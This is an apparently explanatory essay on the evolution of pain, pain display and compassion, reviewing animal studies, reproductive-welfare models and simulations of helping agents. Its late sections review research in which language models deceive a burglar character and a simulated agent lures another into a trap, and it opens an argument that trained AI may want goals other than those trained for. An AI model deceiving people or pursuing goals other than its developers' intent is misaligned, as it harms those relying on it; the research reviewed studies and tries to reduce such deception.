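The squid and amphipod experiments are about nociception, sensitization and behaviour, and do not show that either animal feels anything. Walters argues that researchers can measure how a pain-like state motivates an animal, but cannot conclusively establish what the animal feels, because it cannot tell them. Mice are more like humans, so it is more reasonable to assume that they feel pain, but the fox urine experiment measured only which route they chose. The findings about chronic pain and depression in people concern felt suffering, since patients describe it.

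Some behaviour is hard to explain as a reflex. Walters and colleagues describe octopuses that avoided a chamber where they had been injected with acid in one arm. If the octopuses then received a local anaesthetic before entering a different chamber, they later preferred that chamber. They had learned where the unpleasant state began and where it ended.

*Felt unpleasantness* (2021) proposes that an animal can trade off unpleasant feelings against one another, unlike reflexes. A fox with a sore leg may stay in its den when slightly hungry but hunt when starving. If feelings make such comparisons possible, selection could have favoured felt suffering as well as nociception. However, a nervous system might be able to compare hunger with injury without feeling either, so trade-offs are evidence of feeling but not proof.

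### Ng's model of how much suffering selection produces

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng assumed that some animals feel enjoyment and suffering, and asked how much of each feeling natural selection would produce. In his model, animals that reproduce successfully feel enjoyment and those that fail suffer. A larger difference between enjoyment and suffering gives an animal a stronger motive to do what leads to reproduction. But producing feelings uses resources, so selection limits them.

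Suppose n animals fail for every one that succeeds. The successful one feels an amount of enjoyment E, which costs C<sub>E</sub>, and each failing one feels an amount of suffering S, which costs C<sub>S</sub>. Selection makes E + S as large as possible while keeping the following total fixed:

**C<sub>E</sub> + n × C<sub>S</sub>**

An animal is n times as likely to fail as to succeed, so the resources used for each case of suffering count n times. At the best division of resources, one more unit used for suffering must therefore produce n times as much extra feeling as one more unit used for enjoyment. Ng assumed that both feelings depend on resources in the same way, and that each further unit adds less feeling than the one before (a concave function). Selection then favors using fewer resources for each case of suffering than for each case of enjoyment, so each failing animal suffers less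 than the successful one enjoys.

Ng argued that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment because so many more animals fail, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this conclusion does not follow from his assumptions. If n animals fail for each one that succeeds, and the amount of feeling is the resources used to produce it raised to the power ¾, the successful animal's enjoyment is n³ times the suffering of each failing one. Total enjoyment then exceeds total suffering. The table compares three such functions for n = 8, counting the suffering of each failing animal as 1.

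| Feeling produced by a cost of C | Enjoyment of the successful animal | Total suffering of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| C<sup>¼</sup> | 2 | 8 |
| C<sup>½</sup> | 8 | 8 |
| C<sup>¾</sup> | 512 | 8 |

All three functions are concave, but suffering predominates only in the first. According to the corrected result, total suffering must exceed total enjoyment if the square of the function is also concave. C<sup>¼</sup> meets this condition because its square, C<sup>½</sup>, is concave, but C<sup>¾</sup> does not, because its square, C<sup>1.5</sup>, rises more and more steeply. Nobody knows which of these two functions is closer to how animals produce feelings.

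Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, partly because people perceive differences in length and similar quantities roughly logarithmically. Suppose nine animals fail for each success and the feeling produced is ln(C + 1). If the average cost per animal is 1, total suffering is 0.95 and enjoyment is 2.30. If the average cost is 3, total suffering is 7.19 and enjoyment is 3.00. Groff and Ng suggest that a higher average cost might represent larger animals or more intense experiences, which would involve relatively more suffering. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Groff warned that this interpretation is very speculative.

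The correction shows that counting early deaths isn't enough to show that suffering predominates in nature, because selection might have made each death less painful. It doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, and it doesn't refute Ng's informal argument that most wild animals die soon after birth and so have little chance to enjoy anything.

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* gives several reasons to doubt that selection has reduced pain in animals that mostly die young. Most sea turtle hatchlings die young, but those that survive may live for another 50 to 80 years and need their limbs throughout. Selection acts through the turtles that live to reproduce, so it would favour a strong response to injury even if most hatchlings feel pain only once, when a bird kills them. Reducing pain just for hatchlings would require a way of increasing it later, and struggling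 may sometimes help even a young turtle escape. Adult mayflies are a better candidate for reduced pain because they live for only a day or two and have little time to benefit from protecting a leg.

Hunger is another difficulty for the model. An animal that is hungry nearly every day still has to look for food every day, so selection can't weaken the feeling just because it is common. The model also assumes that selection can adjust suffering exactly, but evolution can only modify existing bodies. Michelle Graham, who responded to Groff's talk, gave the example of the human spine, which still has features inherited from tree-dwelling ancestors.

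To test the model, researchers would need to know what an animal loses by suffering, for example energy or attention, and how that loss grows with the intensity of the suffering. They would also need to separate suffering that affects reproduction from suffering that hardly does. An old animal with arthritis may be in pain for months, but if it has finished breeding and no longer helps its relatives, its pain has almost no effect on fitness and selection can do little to reduce it.

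## What showing suffering does to onlookers

Pain can protect an injured animal by making it rest, but groaning can help only by changing what another animal does. The listener may be a relative with food, a rival or a predator.

### When it pays to show pain

Showing pain raises an injured animal's fitness when

**a × B > c + d × L**

Here a is the chance that the display brings help, B is the fitness that the help adds, and c is the fitness the animal loses by spending energy on the display. The display also adds d to the chance that a rival or predator takes advantage of the animal, which would lower its fitness by L.

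Suppose a woman with a broken leg would gain 10 units of fitness from help and lose 50 if an enemy found her. Crying out uses energy worth 0.5 units of fitness. Near her own camp, crying out gives her a 50% chance of help and adds 2 percentage points to the risk that an enemy finds her, so she gains 5 units on average and loses 1.5. In enemy territory, the chance of help is 5% and the added risk is 20 percentage points, so she gains 0.5 and loses 10.5. She does best if she cries out near camp and keeps quiet in enemy territory.

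The kind of display also affects who notices it. A scream carries a long way, but the clinical psychologist Williams (2023) points out in *Pain* that only those nearby can see a facial expression, and that they are mostly familiar companions.

In *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior*, Williams, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) simulated how showing pain and helping might evolve together. Their model had 100 agents that foraged for energy. Random injuries stopped agents from foraging for 50 steps unless another agent helped them. Each agent inherited one strategy for its own pain (show or hide it) and one for others in pain (help or ignore them). Showing pain and helping both used energy. When an agent died, the agents with the most energy produced its replacement.

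The researchers ran the model 100 times from the same starting population. In 60 runs, every agent ended up hiding its pain and ignoring others' pain, while in 24 every agent showed pain and helped. Only 10 runs ended with just one of the two habits, showing pain or helping, and 6 ended with a mixture of strategies. Showing pain achieves nothing where nobody helps, so the two habits tend to spread or disappear together.

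Fewer agents showed pain when showing it or helping used more energy, or when injuries were more frequent. When healthy agents could steal energy from the injured, showing pain disappeared, but helpers remained. Agents helped only those who showed pain, so once nobody did, being a helper used no energy and selection could no longer act against it. The survival of helpers therefore does not show that helping is robust. The model also left out relatives and the ability to favour past helpers. Both would make helping easier to sustain, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often helping would fail in nature.

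### The pain of altruism

In *The pain of altruism*, Finlay and Syal (2014) propose that human pain became stronger because help was likely. They suggest that ancestors who were motivated to ask for help survived more often than "either the thick-skinned or the stoic", so people now feel and show pain in situations that our close primate relatives do not find painful.

Finlay and Syal's main example is childbirth. They conclude that the opening of the cervix became painful because it predicts a dangerous event, and women who sought help in time were more likely to have surviving children. *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes several of their reasons for doubting the common explanation that labour hurts so much because babies have large heads and the human pelvis is adapted for walking. Labour pains last for hours while the cervix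 opens, which does no particular damage to tissue. Birth is a tighter fit for marmosets, which are among the smallest monkeys, and more of them die from it. Large hoofed animals give birth to big-headed young with little sign of distress. The main difference between human birth and birth in apes and monkeys is that other people assist.

When researchers remove the tears from a picture of someone crying, viewers often interpret the expression as awe, concern or puzzlement. Tears therefore make distress much easier to recognise, although this is evidence about the display, not about how much the person feels.

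The comparison with other species has the same weakness. An antelope giving birth near lions would be safer keeping quiet however much it hurt, so its silence is poor evidence that it feels little pain. *Parturition in Mammals*, a review of birth in many species, describes giving birth as frequently the most painful experience that females have. Pain that starts before any damage could also protect a mother who is alone, by making her stop and find a safe place.

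It is also unclear why a woman would need more pain to call for help when she could cry louder. Finlay and Syal answer that the distress is a handicap that makes the signal credible. Steinkopf (2016), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Pain Communication*, objects that someone who fakes pain does not feel the distress and so does not bear this handicap. An unpleasant feeling is also not a handicap in evolutionary terms unless it lowers survival or reproduction. The peacock's tail is credible because growing it takes energy and it attracts predators, whether or not it is uncomfortable to carry.

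A participant in the forum discussion suggested a better answer. People can question one another about their symptoms, and someone who is really in pain will find it easier to give a consistent account. This is plausible but conjectural, and it would apply mainly to humans. Another participant raised cluster headaches, which are extraordinarily painful though nobody in the ancestral environment could have done anything about them. They don't refute the hypothesis, since they could be a by-product of a pain system that evolved for other reasons, but they show that extreme pain need not have evolved to attract help.

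Finlay (2019), in *The neuroscience of vision and pain*, extends the idea to any social species in which showing pain reliably brings useful help. *The Social Help Hypothesis of Vertebrate Pain Systems*, a preprint, goes further. It proposes that animals without social care have only enough nociceptors to warn them of danger, and that in species with such care, the density of nociceptors rises with how feasible help is and how much the animals need it. The evidence is the share of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that include many nociceptors:

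| Animals | Share of C-fibres |
|---|---|
| Sharks and their relatives | Under 1% |
| Reptiles | 23% |
| Amphibians | 44% |
| Birds | 50–65% |
| Cats | 40–90% |
| Social mammals | 70–83% |

This is conjecture, and the figures fit it only loosely. Amphibians have nearly twice the share that reptiles do, though neither group is known for helping its injured, and the range for cats covers nearly all the values from amphibians to humans. The preprint treats naked mole-rats as a crucial test because they live in large colonies but don't care for injured members, and they are insensitive to some kinds of pain. But the safety and stale air of their burrows, mentioned earlier, could also explain their insensitivity to pain.

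The main evidence against extending the hypothesis beyond humans is that other animals seldom seem to help their wounded. According to Williams, reports of animals other than parents helping injured companions are rare and anecdotal. Among the exceptions she mentions, one species of ant rescues nestmates injured in raids on termites and tends their wounds, and zebrafish stay near an injured companion, which reduces its distress. The rodents described earlier that freed or groomed their companions were in laboratories, and none had to feed or guard a wounded adult for weeks.

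This rarity is compatible with Finlay and Syal's argument that humans are unusual. But it makes the recognisable facial expressions of pain in mice, rats, sheep and horses harder to explain. Some of these expressions may be directed at mothers, since ewes pay more attention to lambs in pain. Company may also be a benefit in itself. When researchers confined a mouse in pain, a free female chose to stay close to it, and this seemed to reduce its pain.

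### Pain in company

If showing pain is useful among friends and dangerous among rivals, animals should adjust their displays to their audience. Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues (2020), in *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, studied this in pairs of male mice. They injected both mice with dilute acetic acid, which makes the abdomen contract, and watched them for 30 minutes. A companion's pain normally heightens a mouse's own only if the two are cagemates. When the researchers blocked receptors for stress hormones in part of the prefrontal cortex, strangers showed the same increase in pain as cagemates. When they put stress hormone into the same area in cagemates, the increase disappeared.

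The researchers then placed each mouse alone on a hot plate for 45 seconds. Mice that had been with a stranger licked and guarded their paws and tried to escape more than before, unless they had received a drug that blocks production of the hormone. Lidhar and colleagues interpret this as pain behaviour that the mice had suppressed until the threat was gone. Stress could also have left the mice more sensitive to heat.

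*Varying perceived social threat modulates pain behavior in male mice* (2011) reports that males showed less pain when confined close to a strange male, and that this depended on testosterone. The researchers think the stress probably reduced the pain itself rather than making the mice hide it. Either way, the stranger would see less weakness. But when metal bars separated the two males, they showed more pain than usual, which is hard to explain if males simply hide pain from strangers. Williams suggests that mild threats increase pain and strong ones reduce it.

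The Mogil Lab, which studies pain and social behaviour, reports that dominant male mice with lasting nerve pain lose their rank between a week and a month after the injury, while females' ranks do not change. *Pain-Associated Tube Isolation Behaviors of Mice in Nonsocial and Social Contexts*, by Morgan, Roberts Nouel and colleagues, reports a similar sex difference in hiding. Both sexes hid in a tube when they were in pain and alone. With two uninjured littermates present, males kept hiding, while females spent much less time in the tubes.

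People can report how much pain they feel, so researchers can measure the feeling separately from the display. In *The influence of communicative relations on facial responses to pain*, Karmann, Lautenbacher and colleagues (2014) applied painful heat to the lower legs of both members of 63 couples. Each person went through the procedure in three conditions: alone, facing an experimenter, and facing their partner. They rated the pain on a screen that the observer could not see.

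| | Alone | With experimenter | With partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain rating, out of 100 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| Painful pulses during which people tightened the muscles around their eyes | 44.5% | 44.0% | 55.2% |

The ratings hardly changed, so people showed more pain to their partners without feeling more. Women showed less pain to the experimenter than when alone, but men showed no consistent difference. Participants knew a camera was filming them throughout, so they may have held back even when alone. *The facial expression of pain in humans considered from a social perspective* (Kappesser, 2019) reviewed nine other experiments and found that social context affected facial expressions in six, but not in a consistent direction.

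These findings suggest another way to interpret a patient who begins to wince when the doctor comes in. People often take this as exaggeration. Williams argues that the patient may have been suppressing the pain among strangers and stopped hiding it when someone who could help arrived. An observer can't tell from the wincing alone which explanation is right.

### Why observers discount pain

People with chronic pain often report that others doubt them, including those close to them. Clinicians consistently rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. The gap is larger when the patient is a woman, expresses a lot of pain, has a psychiatric history or has no obvious cause for the pain. It is also larger among more experienced clinicians.

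Williams explains this discounting as alertness that protects helpers from exploitation by free riders, people who take help they do not need or never return help. Suppose helping someone lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit, and a genuine sufferer later returns 3 units while a faker returns nothing. If ten people have open wounds, a helper who treats them all gains 30 − 10 = 20 units. If ten people complain of back pain and seven are faking, helping them all changes her fitness by 9 − 10 = −1 unit. If she can't tell them apart, she does better to refuse all ten, and three people in real pain get nothing. If only two were faking, she would gain 24 − 10 = 14 units by helping everyone. The explanation therefore depends on how common faking was among our ancestors, which is unknown.

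Pain is easy to fake. According to Steinkopf, both laypeople and medical professionals are poor at telling real pain from faked pain, especially in experiments where they see only a video of someone's behaviour. He compares this with lie detection. People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner alone, and in everyday life they usually discover lies through other information. Similarly, visible signs such as an open wound or a pregnant woman's abdomen make pain credible because they are hard to fake, and they also show what kind of help the person needs.

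When pain has no visible cause, what the sufferer gives up makes it credible. Observers rate someone's pain as stronger if the person avoids enjoyable activities. This avoidance takes time to become convincing, because someone can easily fake misery for ten minutes but would lose a great deal by faking it for ten months. Family members can observe the person for that long, while a doctor may see them only briefly.

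This puts people with invisible pain in a difficult position. A man with chronic back pain who goes to a party may lose credibility, even though Williams thinks that early and regular activity helps prevent pain from becoming chronic. If he stays home to convince others, he may prolong his pain.

Alertness to free riders may reasonably explain why people doubt pain that has no visible cause, but it is a less convincing explanation for some of the other findings. Experienced clinicians may underestimate pain because they have become used to seeing it, and the greater underestimation of women's pain may come from stereotypes. Part of the effect of expressing more pain may also be statistical, since a report of 9 out of 10 can be underestimated by more than a report of 2.

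### What compassion responds to

Compassion could in principle follow a person's loss of fitness instead of their suffering. The two usually go together, but they can come apart:

| | Loses fitness | Loses no fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Suffers visibly | A child with a dangerous fever, crying for her mother | A widow of 80 with no living relatives, weeping for her husband |
| Does not suffer visibly | A contented man of 25 who doesn't know that an illness has made him infertile | A healthy man of 25 enjoying his lunch |

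The widow can't have more children and has no relatives whose reproduction she could affect, so her husband's death leaves her fitness unchanged. The infertile man can now expect to have no children. Yet most people who met all four would feel compassion for the child and the widow and notice nothing about either man.

Someone who saw the infertile man's test results before he did might feel sorry for him, probably because she expected him to be unhappy or to miss something he valued. If she learned that he had never wanted children, she would probably feel much less sorry, although his loss of fitness would be the same.

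*Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism* (Wu and Han, 2021) provides some experimental evidence that compassion follows perceived suffering. When people did not believe that a pained expression reflected real pain, they judged the person to be suffering less and donated less money. Their brain responses to the expression were also weaker within 200 milliseconds of the face appearing. The display alone was not enough to produce the full response. The study did not vary anyone's fitness, though, so the comparison between the widow and the infertile man remains a thought experiment.

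Evolution could have linked compassion only to things our ancestors could perceive, such as crying, limping and trembling, which were signs that help might do a lot of good. They could not see a man's infertility, and could have done little about it if they had. The widow's tears arouse compassion because they resemble the signs of need that made it useful.

People also help others who show no sign of suffering. Someone who sees a toddler walking happily towards a cliff will run to stop him, and an unconscious accident victim may arouse concern. In both cases, the helper can recognise the danger or imagine the suffering to come.

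An experiment could test the idea more directly by asking people about two patients aged 55, a man and a woman, who are in equal pain and have no relatives. The man can probably still have children, while the woman almost certainly can't. If compassion depends on loss of fitness, people should feel much more for the man. If it depends on suffering, they should feel about the same for both, apart from any general difference in how they respond to men and women. Repeating the comparison with patients aged 25 would show how large that difference is.

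## Experiments that evolve or build concern in artificial agents

Artificial agents are robots or programs that take in information about their surroundings and choose actions. Researchers can use them to run experiments that are impossible with human evolution, such as replacing relatives with strangers to see whether compassion still appears. In some experiments, selection acts on a population of agents and researchers see whether helping spreads, which tests ultimate explanations. In others, designers install a mechanism modelled on empathy and measure what the agent then does, which tests proximate mechanisms. An agent that helps because of an installed mechanism is therefore no evidence that selection would have favoured that mechanism. In most of these experiments, each agent has a score that selection or training rewards, so researchers can check whether helping raises it.

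### Robots that evolved to share food

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) describes an early experiment with groups of ten small wheeled robots. A robot could push a small token to a white wall by itself and earn 1 unit of fitness. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned 1 unit for every robot in the group. The fitness a robot gave up by helping with a large token depended on how long the job took, so the experimenters could not easily set it in advance.

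Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, solved this problem by making the robots choose who got the food. They simulated groups of eight robots in an arena with eight food items. When a robot pushed an item to the white wall, it either kept a reward worth c or gave the other seven robots a reward worth b, split equally among them. Each robot's six sensors fed a small neural network, and 33 genes set the strengths of its 33 connections. One network output determined whether the robot shared.

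The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. For a relatedness of about one half, they grouped six copies of one robot with two robots that differed from the copies and from each other. The probability that two randomly chosen members of this group are identical is (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or about 0.54. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran each combination in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes.

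Sharing spread in every combination where r was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and almost disappeared when r was smaller. When the two were equal, selection should favor neither more nor less sharing, and the average level stayed close to its starting value of one half. The populations also diverged in these cases, with more than ten times as much variation between them as in the others.

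Sharing never raised the score of the robot that shared. Suppose each robot delivers one item, and can either keep it for 1 point (c) or share it, which gives the other robots a total of 4 points (b). If everyone in a group shares, each robot receives 4 points. A robot that keeps its item while the others share receives 5, because it still gets the points they give. Keepers therefore take over a population of unrelated robots, and everyone ends up with 1 point. In a group of eight clones, either all the robots have a gene for keeping or none do, so groups of sharers outscore groups of keepers by 4 to 1.

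The close fit is partly a result of the design, since the researchers set the costs and benefits in the scoring and made them additive. Mathematical versions of the rule usually assume that genes have small, independent effects, but in two sets of evolved populations the researchers examined, a single moderate mutation changed the amount of food a robot collected by more than 25% in over 40% of cases, and the effect of one mutation often depended on another. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can hold even when mutations have large, interacting effects. This is harder to show in animals because nobody can measure the costs and benefits so exactly.

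Waibel and colleagues did not move evolved sharers into groups of strangers, but the robots would presumably have kept sharing, because they had no memory and their sensors could not distinguish a clone from a stranger. They resemble the imaginary fig wasps described earlier, whose indiscriminate help always reached the right recipient in the conditions where it evolved. Over further generations among strangers, selection would have removed sharing, as it did in the unrelated groups.

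The robots' sharing is biological altruism, but it involves none of the psychology of compassion. They could not detect whether another robot had eaten, so they had no equivalent of noticing a need, and their behavior gives no reason to attribute feelings to them.

Selection can also produce agents that avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots without memory evolved in pairs for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones came to help often, while those paired with unrelated robots came to help less than a comparison group of unrelated robots that couldn't see their partners and so helped only by accident.

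### Language models in a simulated tribe

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used far more sophisticated agents. Each was a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of human writing to produce text. It received written descriptions of a prehistoric world and replied with its next action. Agents could gather plants, hunt, talk, rob, fight, have children and give away health points. An agent died when it ran out of points or reached age 20. Having a child took 10 points, and the child started with only 3, so it usually needed feeding. Killing large prey quickly took about four hunters.

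Every run began with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, and kin-focused agents about their family. Selfish agents wanted to survive and have children but not to look after them. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
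|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from other agents | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation and strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. Selfish agents survived least often overall, in 4 of 20 runs, but in the standard setting they survived as often as reciprocal agents. The researchers also argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, and they cite the runs with less time to talk as an example. But reciprocal agents survived more often in those runs. With four runs per setting, the difference is a single run and could easily be chance.

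Selection explains very little of the helping, because the researchers wrote each type's motive into its instructions. They described universal agents, for example, as people who care even about those who hurt them and who never rob or fight. The instructions for all agents included a long form to complete about each hunt, with entries for whether the winner had shared fairly, whether he was a free rider and how to retaliate. The model could draw on human writing for what the instructions left open, such as how a fair person divides a carcass. Another language model could identify an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time, so the agents mostly did what their instructions described.

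Selection changed only the number of agents of each type. Children always inherited their parent's type, without mutation, so no new motive could arise. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual behaviour follows instructions and regard only the rise and fall of the types as emergent. Even that depends on how they defined the types, because selfish agents neglected their own newborns, which would put them at a serious disadvantage however they treated everyone else. A useful control would be to give each newborn a type at random. Selection could then no longer favour any type, so any remaining helping would come from the instructions and the model's training.

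Agents sometimes kept helping others after it had stopped helping them survive. One kin-focused agent kept giving points to its children until it could not recover. But its instructions described someone who takes risks for relatives, so this shows how well the model played that role. The agents could also write convincingly about caring for others because people have written a great deal about it, so such text is not evidence that the agents felt anything.

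### Observing a need and sharing it

The second kind of experiment starts with the mechanism. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents that must keep an internal energy level within a safe range, much as an animal's body regulates its temperature. An agent's "drive" is a number that grows as the agent's energy moves away from the ideal level. The agent learns by trial and error, and its reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next.

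The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. At each step, an agent that goes without food has a 10% chance of dropping from high to low energy. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

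Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- **No empathy:** it registers only its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy:** it also observes the Partner's energy.
- **Affective empathy:** it cannot observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counts towards its own.
- **Full empathy:** it observes the Partner's energy and also shares its drive.

The experiment's settings determine what each version should learn. The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of a 2.95 rise in its drive, an average loss of about 0.3. Without the shared drive, it gains nothing in return, so it should always eat. With the shared drive, passing also removes half of the Partner's 2.95, a gain of about 1.5, so it should pass. If both are hungry, eating removes 2.95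 and passing only half as much, so the Possessor should feed itself first.

Possessors with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. Those with affective or full empathy kept both agents going for much longer. With affective empathy alone, the Possessor had a reason to help because it shared the Partner's need, but it passed food often and indiscriminately because it could not tell when the Partner was hungry. With full empathy it could also observe the need, so it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

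The same pattern appeared in two harder tasks. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the second, both agents moved around a field and occasionally had accidents that left them unable to move until the other agent fed them. Since each might later need the other's help, reciprocity could in principle have been worthwhile, but agents without the shared drive still did not learn to help.

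In the simulation so far, the Possessor received the Partner's exact energy level. In a further experiment, each agent instead showed its state through a display of five numbers, loosely comparable to a facial expression. The same fixed rule turned energy into a display in both agents. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own displays, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's displays. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the fetching task, with and without this training.

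| What the Possessor had | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| The Partner's display, no shared drive | 356 | 368 |
| An estimate of the Partner's energy, no shared drive | 342 | 295 |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Shared drive and the Partner's display | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Shared drive and an estimate of the Partner's energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so the Possessors in the first two rows hardly fed it. Untrained Possessors with a shared drive helped a surprising amount. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy varying continuously in this task. Even an untrained estimate changes when the Partner's energy changes, so feeding the Partner may sometimes have lowered the estimated need by chance. The training relied on both agents having the same displays. An agent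 might badly misread a partner with different displays, but the researchers did not test this.

They conclude that prosocial behaviour requires, at a minimum, an internal motivation for the well-being of others. This holds for their agents, which learned from their own rewards, but not for helping in general, since the food-sharing robots evolved to share without any such motivation.

Helping always improved the agent's score in these experiments because the designers had included the Partner's need in that score. The researchers did not remove the shared drive after training to see whether helping continued. An agent that had stopped learning would keep helping, because its learned behavior would no longer change. One that kept learning should gradually stop helping, since agents that never had a shared drive did not help.

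The shared drive is also closer to personal distress than to compassion. The Possessor could reduce its share of the Partner's drive only by feeding the Partner, whereas people in Batson's experiments had the option of leaving. A similar test would let the Possessor hide the Partner's display, which would set its estimate of the Partner's need to zero. The Possessor would then get more reward from hiding the display whenever that took less effort than fetching food. An agent built to reduce the Partner's actual need would gain nothing by hiding the display. Neither result would show that the agent felt distress, since "drive" here is a number calculated from an energy level.

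### A fixed weight on another's payoff

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separated predicting a partner from caring what happens to it. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions by comparing the outcomes they expect with those they prefer, while also valuing information. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent gave a fixed weight λ to its partner's expected payoff and 1 − λ to its own.

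If q is the chance that the partner will cooperate, the weighted payoff from cooperating exceeds the weighted payoff from defecting when

**λ > (1 + q) / 5**

An agent therefore needs a weight above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate, but only above 0.2 to cooperate with one who is sure to defect. The threshold is lower for a defector because the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the defector gains 4, while with a cooperator the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3. An agent that simply adds up weighted payoffs is thus especially easy to exploit.

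In the simulations, pairs with a weight of 0.3 both cooperated in about 20% of rounds. That share rose to 53% at a weight of 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Agents with a weight of zero never cooperated with each other, even when they could learn to predict their partners. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It earned 0 points per round, while the partner earned 5.

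Helping persisted here after it stopped serving the agent's own payoff, but only because the designers had fixed the weight. Selection might not preserve that weight. Suppose agents that always cooperate are rare in a population of defectors, who mostly earn 1 point from one another. The cooperators earn 3 points when they meet each other and nothing when they meet defectors, so they spread only if more than a third of their meetings are with other cooperators.

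Planning ahead increased cooperation without any increase in concern. Against a tit-for-tat player, agents with a weight of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered only the current round and in 95% when they looked one round further, because cooperating now earned cooperation later. Albarracin and colleagues use "empathy" to mean only this weight. They say that they do not model shared emotion and that their results cannot show where concern for others comes from.

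### Making a model represent itself and others alike

The perception-action model, in which observers use their own representations of a state to understand someone else's, inspired a method called self-other overlap. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) applied it to three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured how much the activity in one layer differed between the two sentences and adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

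They then tested the models on a scenario in which the model and Bob both want a valuable object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks where it is. Sending Bob to the other room counted as deception. The last two columns show results for different stories, in which almost all answers were deceptive before training.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
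|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob had seen the object in a different place, two of the models always correctly identified where he thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time.

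The training never specified an honest answer. Vaiana, replying to a critic on LessWrong, wrote that he would have expected the models to give each answer about equally often, because the method pushes both representations towards each other. Instead, the models usually gave the answer they would give to themselves. He conceded that the experiments had not shown that the honesty extends robustly to other situations, and that the team had not compared the method with ordinary training on honest answers. The smallest model's failure in the treasure hunt is a reason for caution about whether the honesty extends that far.

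Carauleanu and colleagues also tested overlap training on simple simulated agents. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that did not know followed it. The blue agent received more reward if it lured the red one into a trap at the false landmark. After overlap training, the blue agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though its reward still favoured deception. But the researchers applied the pressure towards overlap throughout this training and did not remove it to see whether the deception came back.

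This result may have little to do with concern. In this experiment, the red agent was out of sight in the "self" case and nearby in the "other" case, with the situation otherwise the same. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as though the red one were not there, so it would go straight to the goal out of something more like indifference than consideration. Telling Bob the truth is also not the same as helping someone in need. To test for concern, researchers would need situations in which the other agent needs something the model would not want for itself.

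Carauleanu and colleagues draw a comparison with human brains, citing evidence that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's. Those people can report that the pain hurts, but the overlap in the language models is between responses to two sentences about a burglary, which gives no reason to think that either response involves a feeling. Similar overlap can also develop without a rule that requires it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, found shared patterns for self and other in small networks trained on a cooperative game, where "distress" meant only a loss of energy.

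## Whether the evolutionary account applies to trained AI systems

The food-sharing robots acquired their behaviour over hundreds of generations of selection, but developers produce language models by training them. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI think human evolution shows how this could go wrong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured the ancestors of humans for one thing, their fitness.
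2. The result was a creature that wants other things, such as sex without children or the safety of a stranger's child.
3. Training resembles selection, because it changes a system again and again and keeps what improves a score.
4. A trained system may therefore want something other than what its developers trained it for.

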